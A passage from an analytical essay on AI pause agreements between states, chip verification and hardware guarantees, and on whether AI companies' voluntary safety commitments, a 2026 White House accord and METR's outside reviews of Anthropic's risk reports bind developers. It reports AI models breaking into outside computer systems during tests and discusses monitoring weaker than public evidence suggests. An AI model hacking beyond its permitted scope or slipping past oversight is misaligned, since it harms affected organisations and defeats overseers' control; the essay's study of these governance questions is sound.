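This seems to favour measures that keep the follower behind. Export controls limit its access to chips, and restrictions on distillation (training one model on another's output) limit diffusion. Halving diffusion in Gan's model lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. But a weaker follower may also expect a smaller share of control, which makes a pause worth less to it without changing the value of a successful breakout. If the follower expects 40% instead of half, the agreement lasts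 only until month 2.9. Gan doesn't model the two effects together, so it is unclear which is larger. Amodei's proposal could produce both, because it combines coordination with China and continued export controls.

### How much weight month 18.9 can bear

The inputs are illustrative, as Gan says. Gan had no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and simply chose a number for the cost of monitoring. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan also fixes the leader's window for a secret advance at 12 months. If that window shrinks with computing power too, the date can move from 18.9 to 12.4.

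The game also uses lower risks than the scenario behind it. If racing carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation can be supported only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where development at full speed carries a 25% risk, a pause is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately. Fear alone therefore can't be relied on to hold a pause together, since too much of it undermines the threat that deters cheating.

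Overtaking a paused rival is worthwhile only if the follower can do something decisive with its temporary lead. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6.

The date is not a forecast. The mechanism is more robust, because the window shrinks whenever computing power grows while the models do not improve. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months, far beyond any date in Gan's example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a slower build-up of chips or much worse consequences for cheating.

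### What inspectors could count

Computing power is the natural thing to monitor. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that large-scale AI development needs big clusters of chips that outsiders can detect, that governments can control who gets the chips, and that inspectors can measure what the chips do. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

Under Plan A, each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Training records would help inspectors work out what a cluster had been used for. For example, if a data centre's chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and its records account for 80, the operator would have to explain the other 20.

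Undeclared chips are harder to deal with. Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one secret data centre, but no number of clean inspections can prove that none exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this asymmetry among the main challenges, though it concludes that verification may be workable.

Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). Gan's model suggests that the remaining 1.5% matters. In its main scenario, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce, and the rest of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. A secret project of about that size could catch a paused leader within a year if it could also draw on the leader's ideas. Plan A would make AI research public, which should help each side notice what the other is working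 on but would also give a secret project many ideas to use.

In 2026 these methods were at very different stages. Counting chips and visiting data centres mostly require access, which governments could grant. Proving what a chip has computed, without revealing the model or the data, requires tools that are still immature. Plan A estimates that the verification technology will take one or two years to develop, and that states would then have about ten years before untrackable computing power becomes feasible. Both figures are judgments. An agreement signed before the tools were ready would have to rely on inspectors, who would see more of a country's secrets than a well-designed device would reveal.

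### Guarantees built into the chips

Such a device could sit beside the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small guarantee processor that would provide verifiable claims about what the chip has done and enforce rules on what it may do. This could show that the chip had stayed within an agreed limit without anyone having to inspect the work.

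Rivals would have to trust the device, and each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the chip down if their outputs differ. A state could then trust the result without trusting the other side's component. The two blocs would still need a secure enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, and they could nest one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

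Rival states would also need to monitor the chip factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one, but with 100 the chance would be only about 10%. Sampling therefore gives some protection against secretly training a large model, which would take a great many compromised chips, but less against stealing a finished model, which might take only one.

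These hardware guarantees were not ready in 2026. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites an estimate that the technology could still need "several years". New devices would also not cover the powerful chips already in use, which states would have to register and monitor by other means. Hardware guarantees might therefore suit a pause in the 2030s, as in Plan A, but could not support one that began next year.

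### Progress that needs few chips

All these methods track chips, but AI also improves when researchers find better algorithms, and some of that research needs only small experiments or none. A country could keep every large data centre idle and still learn how to train a much better model once the pause ended or the country chose to abandon it.

If secret improvements in algorithms doubled each chip's effective computing power every six months, and the number of chips also doubled every six months, total effective computing power would double every three months. In Gan's model, this would move the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 11.

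Safety research makes the problem worse, because it is supposed to continue during a joint pause, and understanding a model better can also help someone improve it. Inspectors would have to judge what researchers were trying to learn, which they couldn't do by counting chips. Plan A proposes making the research public. Amodei proposes that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, which could also let them see more of the research than visiting inspectors would. Either arrangement would be hard to extend to military laboratories, where states have the strongest reasons to keep secrets.

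### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

Gan assumes that each country would most like to advance while its rival stays paused. Katzke and Futerman dispute this for superintelligence. Advocates of a race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same beliefs make racing a bad idea.

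If a state is about to gain the power to defeat all others, its rivals have reason to attack its data centres before it succeeds. The leader could avoid an attack only if its rivals failed to notice its progress or thought they were winning themselves. Secrecy is unlikely to last, and a race close enough for both sides to think they were winning would leave no time for safety. A system that could overwhelm any army would also be disastrous if its makers lost control of it. Whoever controlled it would hold overwhelming power at home, which in the United States would threaten the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

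If a state takes these dangers seriously, it prefers mutual restraint to winning the race. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

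The two models differ mainly over how dangerous it is to win. With Gan's numbers, a joint pause becomes better than a successful breakout once a lone racer's risk of catastrophe passes 34%. Above that level the game becomes a trust dilemma, and below it a country still has to fear detection. How long a pause could last therefore depends partly on how dangerous leaders believe winning is, and they disagree. Amodei thinks developers can build powerful AI safely, and a government that agreed with him would have little reason to prefer a joint pause to victory.

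Katzke and Futerman also treat a state as one actor. Concentrated power endangers a country's citizens but may appeal to the officials who would hold it, and those officials would decide whether to race. This objection applies less to the danger of a preventive attack, which threatens those officials too.

Even a state that fears superintelligence may race to build it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If American leaders consider Chinese control as bad as extinction, they will go ahead. But if inspections convinced them that the chance of China building it was below 10%, they would do better to wait. Cooperation is easier here than in a prisoner's dilemma, because monitoring only has to reassure each side that the other is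 holding back.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

A joint pause may fail or never start, leaving one country well ahead. Its rivals might then consider a preventive attack. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States, as the likely leader, could reduce that danger by promising not to use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival.

Such a promise is hard to believe because the country that makes it would later be far stronger. Penalties that seem large today could look trivial to a state that dominates the world. Its intentions could also change, through an election or because power changed what its leaders wanted. So even a rival that completely trusts the present government may doubt the promise.

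A state can show good intentions by paying a cost that an aggressive state would refuse to pay, but spending money up front doesn't work here. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a peaceful state and 60 to an aggressive one, which also expects to dominate its rivals afterwards. The aggressive state would pay any price that the peaceful one would. Spending fails for the same reason when the costs fall due later regardless of what the state does.

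A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more useful. A public pledge puts the leading state's reputation at stake, but voters may not punish a government for breaking a pledge to an adversary, and a dominant state may no longer need anyone's trust. Patell and Guest consider a refundable deposit more promising, with the leading state's assets held in escrow. But the deposit would have to be worth more than dominating the world, and it would have to be kept out of reach of a state that might be strong enough to take it back.

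Alternatively, the leader could take a step that would make it difficult or impossible to endanger its rivals' survival, even if it later wanted to. Patell and Guest call this a "foreclosure guarantee". For example, developers could build AI systems that can't design certain weapons, or that refuse to help anyone with them. The leader could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its models should behave.

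Such a guarantee would reassure rivals completely if they could be certain of it, but nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably, and anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can cheaply undo its training. Rivals would have to verify the known systems and confirm that there were no secret ones. A harmless model could still contribute to ordinary science that had military uses, or help to build a successor without the same limits. A guarantee that passed from each model to the next might solve that last problem, but would also make it harder for people to correct a model with bad goals.

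Patell and Guest think that a combination of measures could still be enough, because a rival doesn't need certainty to refrain from war. It may doubt that decisive superiority is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If a rival puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, it faces a 6% risk, and a promise that halves the last chance to 20% reduces the risk to 3%. If the rival expects the advantage to be temporary, the promise also doesn't need to last as long. Regular diplomacy could help by showing whether the leader's intentions are changing, though an aggressive state could easily offer the same verbal assurances as a peaceful one.

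A believable promise of this kind could also help a pause last, since control is worth less to a country that has bound itself not to exploit it. If both countries made such a promise and the value of control in Gan's example fell from 4 to 3, the critical window would shrink to about 4.6 months and the pause could last until nearly month 30. If the value fell to 2, a successful breakout would be worth no more than a joint pause.

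## Have AI developers' voluntary commitments bound them?

By early December 2026, no two states had agreed to pause AI development, but AI companies had been making safety promises for more than three years. These promises have led companies to publish documents, run tests and add some safeguards. There is little sign that these promises stopped any company from building a model it wanted to build. In 2026, the company with the clearest promise to pause made that promise conditional.

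| Commitment | How specific | Who checks | Stated cost of breach | Depends on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly general aims | Nobody appointed | None | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A deadline for publishing a framework, whose limits each company sets | Nobody appointed | None | No |
| Companies' own frameworks | Often detailed, but the company can rewrite them | Mostly the company | None in the framework, fines under some laws | Often |
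| White House accord, 2026 | Four layers of oversight, with no limit on what a model may do | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its board | None | No |

### Scoring the 2023 promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Crowell & Moring, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft, helping people recognise AI-generated content, and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best of mid-2023, and the companies meant to keep them until laws on the same subjects took effect.

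Another law firm, Slaughter and May, pointed out that the companies would have tested their models anyway, and that the commitment gave no detail on what the tests would involve or who would run them. A company can keep such a promise without changing what it does, just as a state can comply with a shallow treaty without changing its policies.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over 50%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

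Those scores measure what companies disclose, which is only loosely related to what they do. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't explain how would score zero, and it might have good reason to keep quiet. A high score is also weak evidence that the commitments changed anything, because the study did not compare signatories with similar companies that had promised nothing. The study does show how little an outsider could confirm two years later, and nobody can penalise a company for failing to protect its weights if even a diligent researcher can't tell whether it has.

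### Seoul and the deadline in Paris

The next promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

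The deadline had a visible effect. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris, Peter Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Ten had signed at the Seoul summit, and Nvidia and Magic had signed afterwards, so eight of the 20 signatories had apparently missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so only the other nine might have published because of the promise.

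The commitment to publish was easy to meet. xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models, and the company promised a final version within three months but took about six. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so two companies could both keep the Seoul commitments while accepting very different risks.

Breaking the commitments also had few consequences. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model but did not publish a report on its safety testing until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them, and it faced no further consequences. No one had been appointed to decide who was right, so the dispute could not lead to a finding or a penalty.

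### Clauses for when a rival moves ahead

The companies' own frameworks contain the most detailed promises, and several include a way out. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework says that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

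Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

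There is a reasonable case for such clauses. A company that holds back alone may lose its place to a more careless one, and the public then faces the danger anyway. In the model of safety pledges in a race, the pledge can spread because it releases honest teams from their promise when a rival hasn't signed. A conditional promise is also more believable than an unconditional one that everyone expects the company to drop under pressure.

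In that model, each team can see whether the other has signed. Under the companies' clauses, however, each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met. It must judge whether a rival's AI model is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, usually without access to either. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 10% chance in a given year of wrongly concluding that a rival has moved ahead unsafely. The chance that at least one of them relaxes its safeguards by mistake is then 41%, and after that the other four can relax theirs with good reason.

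The argument about small extra risks is also weak because it is free-rider reasoning. If five developers each add an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own share small, but together they create a risk of nearly 10%. And since the rival has promised nothing in return, the clause binds nobody to restraint and only describes when the company will stop restraining itself.

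OpenAI's conditions limit the damage somewhat, because they require a public announcement and rule out matching the least careful competitor. How much they limit it depends on OpenAI's own judgement of whether the overall risk has risen.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards. The company promised that if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, it would pause training until it had improved them. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, although a footnote added in 2024 weakened it.

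Anthropic's policy did have some effect. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it activated the stricter protections the policy required for such models. Those protections took money and effort but didn't stop the release. The promise to pause was never tested in the same way.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the strictest safeguards into the second category. According to *Time* magazine, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In return, it promised to publish regular risk reports, a roadmap of planned safety work, and outside reviews in some circumstances.

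Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were moving quickly. The company also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was less clear-cut than it had hoped, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could reach the highest level of security without government help.

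Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the magazine the change showed that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He welcomed the greater transparency but worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any one moment causing alarm.

Anthropic's account of its incentives is probably right, but the company knew it had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when pausing puts the company at a disadvantage. This promise carried no penalty and Anthropic's board could amend it, so the company could drop it when it might have started to bind. The new condition is also hard to check. Several companies could each believe they are not in the lead, and then none of them would have to wait.

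In 2018, after employees protested its military work, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He concedes that this may have been the right decision, but says companies often make bold ethical commitments when the public is watching and quietly retreat when their interests change.

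### The accord of 29 September 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 commitments, were not part of it.

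The agreement is officially the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" here is the administration's name for AI in general. The text itself bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models, the most advanced ones, should have:

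1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of its board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that problems are fixed.

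The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The text leaves open whether Congress should eventually turn the four steps into law.

This commitment specifies who oversees a company but sets no level of danger at which the company must stop. A company could set up all four layers, receive an alarming report from its auditor and release the model anyway without obviously breaking the commitment.

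The accord also has no stated penalty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), noted that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Asked how it would work, he said that the companies themselves were at stake if something went wrong and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). His answer has some merit, since AI companies share a reputation, as chemical companies and nuclear operators do. But nuclear operators inspected one another's plants, and the accord gives no company a right to examine another's models.

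Supervision became a little firmer in the following weeks. On 4 October Trump chose the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to lead an AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

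On 3 December it met the six companies and announced the first dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

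The dates improve the accord because they let outsiders check whether a company is late. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor, which was not possible with a promise to set up "robust" controls. Outsiders will not be able to see whether the auditor is any good or what it has found.

### Was it a good agreement?

Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought that the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". Two of the signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario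 Amodei of Anthropic, were more modest, and each described it as a start.

The critics' main complaint was that the companies had agreed to supervise themselves. Narayanan's colleague Robin Jia questioned relying so heavily on self-policing when the consequences of hacking incidents would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the risks. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported these reactions and added that companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

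The internal layers may not be enough, because an internal team helps only if executives have to listen to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report from the same day that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. But companies do sometimes hold back without a joint agreement. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Bad publicity and the fear of another incident may explain that decision better than any written commitment.

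In 2025, Wildeford defended voluntary commitments more generally, arguing that they let governments find out which safety practices work before making them compulsory. Airlines, for example, adopted many safety standards through their own associations before regulators took them over. He doubted that AI would allow as much time. Aviation had decades to develop its rules, and could learn from crashes that harmed only the people nearby.

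The accord could be that kind of trial if the audits produce methods a later law could adopt. It would do harm if Congress treated it as a substitute for a law, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did with its voluntary programme for investment banks before 2008. Duball reports that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

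Anthropic had already begun to try something like the accord's third layer. In September 2026 Amodei committed the company, whatever its rivals did, to giving embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. Before that arrangement took effect, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report, published in August, that covered misalignment, the danger that models will pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog ai.rud.is.

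In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk rating of "low" was probably right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

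An outside reader can therefore test whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, and can tell the public when the unpublished evidence looks worse. Nobody could do this much for the 2023 commitments. This approach also distinguishes risks that are low because models are weak from risks that are low for other reasons, which a rating of "low" does not. The first kind will not stay low as models improve.

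This review could not check the underlying evidence. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have removed passages or vetoed publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under such terms, the public sees only the reviews that a company is willing to release, and if no review appears, people can't tell whether one was vetoed or never written.

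A second round in November, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself, gave METR much more access and the right to say when Anthropic had removed something. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy since February.

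More access did not mean that the public learned more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. Arms inspections involve the same trade-off between transparency and secrecy. METR also warns that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

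Preparing for outside review can also help a developer find its own mistakes before the reviewers have read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material for METR noticed that the search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR (2026) also wrote in May that, after reviewing Anthropic's February report on automated research, it expected the company to revise the public version.

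SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can be a real check, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

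METR published unflattering conclusions a month later, which counts against the charge that it is too friendly to be critical. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR could report that a warning threshold might have been crossed but could not require Anthropic to act. The nuclear industry's inspectors could turn to an insurer and a regulator when they were ignored.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

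A voluntary promise can become legally binding after a company makes it, most directly through a law that requires companies to write down their safety practices and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has done this since January 2026 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents to the state. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or their compliance with the framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in 2027.

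Whether a developer has broken the California law can depend on the wording of its own framework. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A court could now have to decide such a dispute, which before 2026 would have been about the company's good faith.

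The law still lets a company rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The fine for a single violation is also small, at $1 million compared with the $2 trillion valuation that, according to Basu, Anthropic sought in its leaked share prospectus.

The European Union's penalties are larger than those under any of the American measures, and closer to the penalty F that a binding promise needs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign must assess and reduce severe risks under a framework that the EU's AI Office can examine. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety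 and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it does in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US federal government has mostly avoided compulsion. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models, and the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The law firm Haug Partners describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to publish and carry out plans for catastrophic risks. The bill's revenue threshold is the same as California's.

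Under existing law, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that falsely advertises that it tests every model for dangerous abilities may be breaking the law, even if it made the claim voluntarily. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking a safety pledge. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys.

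This power is harder to use against vague promises. An investigator can show that a company did not hire an auditor by the end of December, but would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust". Strict enforcement could also lead developers to promise less in public, because saying less reduces their risk. Like the California law, the rule against deception punishes a company for misdescribing what it does, and a company that openly announces it is retreating from a commitment has not deceived anyone.

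Courts might also use voluntary standards to decide whether a company was negligent. Wildeford explains that judges often compare a company's conduct with what others in its field normally do. If most developers hire outside auditors, one that didn't would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. So if Nvidia or Google complied with the accord, a company that never signed could face more legal risk. But a negligence claim can succeed only after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause. OpenAI already faces a class action after its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, although Duball's account suggests that the case rests mainly on a computer crime law.

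Contracts are the only route here that can stop a company from changing its mind, because neither side can rewrite a contract alone. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence is a small example. A developer could also give its auditor the right to publish without permission, guarantee access for several years, and agree in advance to pay a large sum if it ended the arrangement early. These contracts should carry less antitrust risk than a pact between competitors, because each company would sign separately with its auditor. The accord leaves the terms to each company, so the contracts due by 31 December will largely determine how effective its third layer is.
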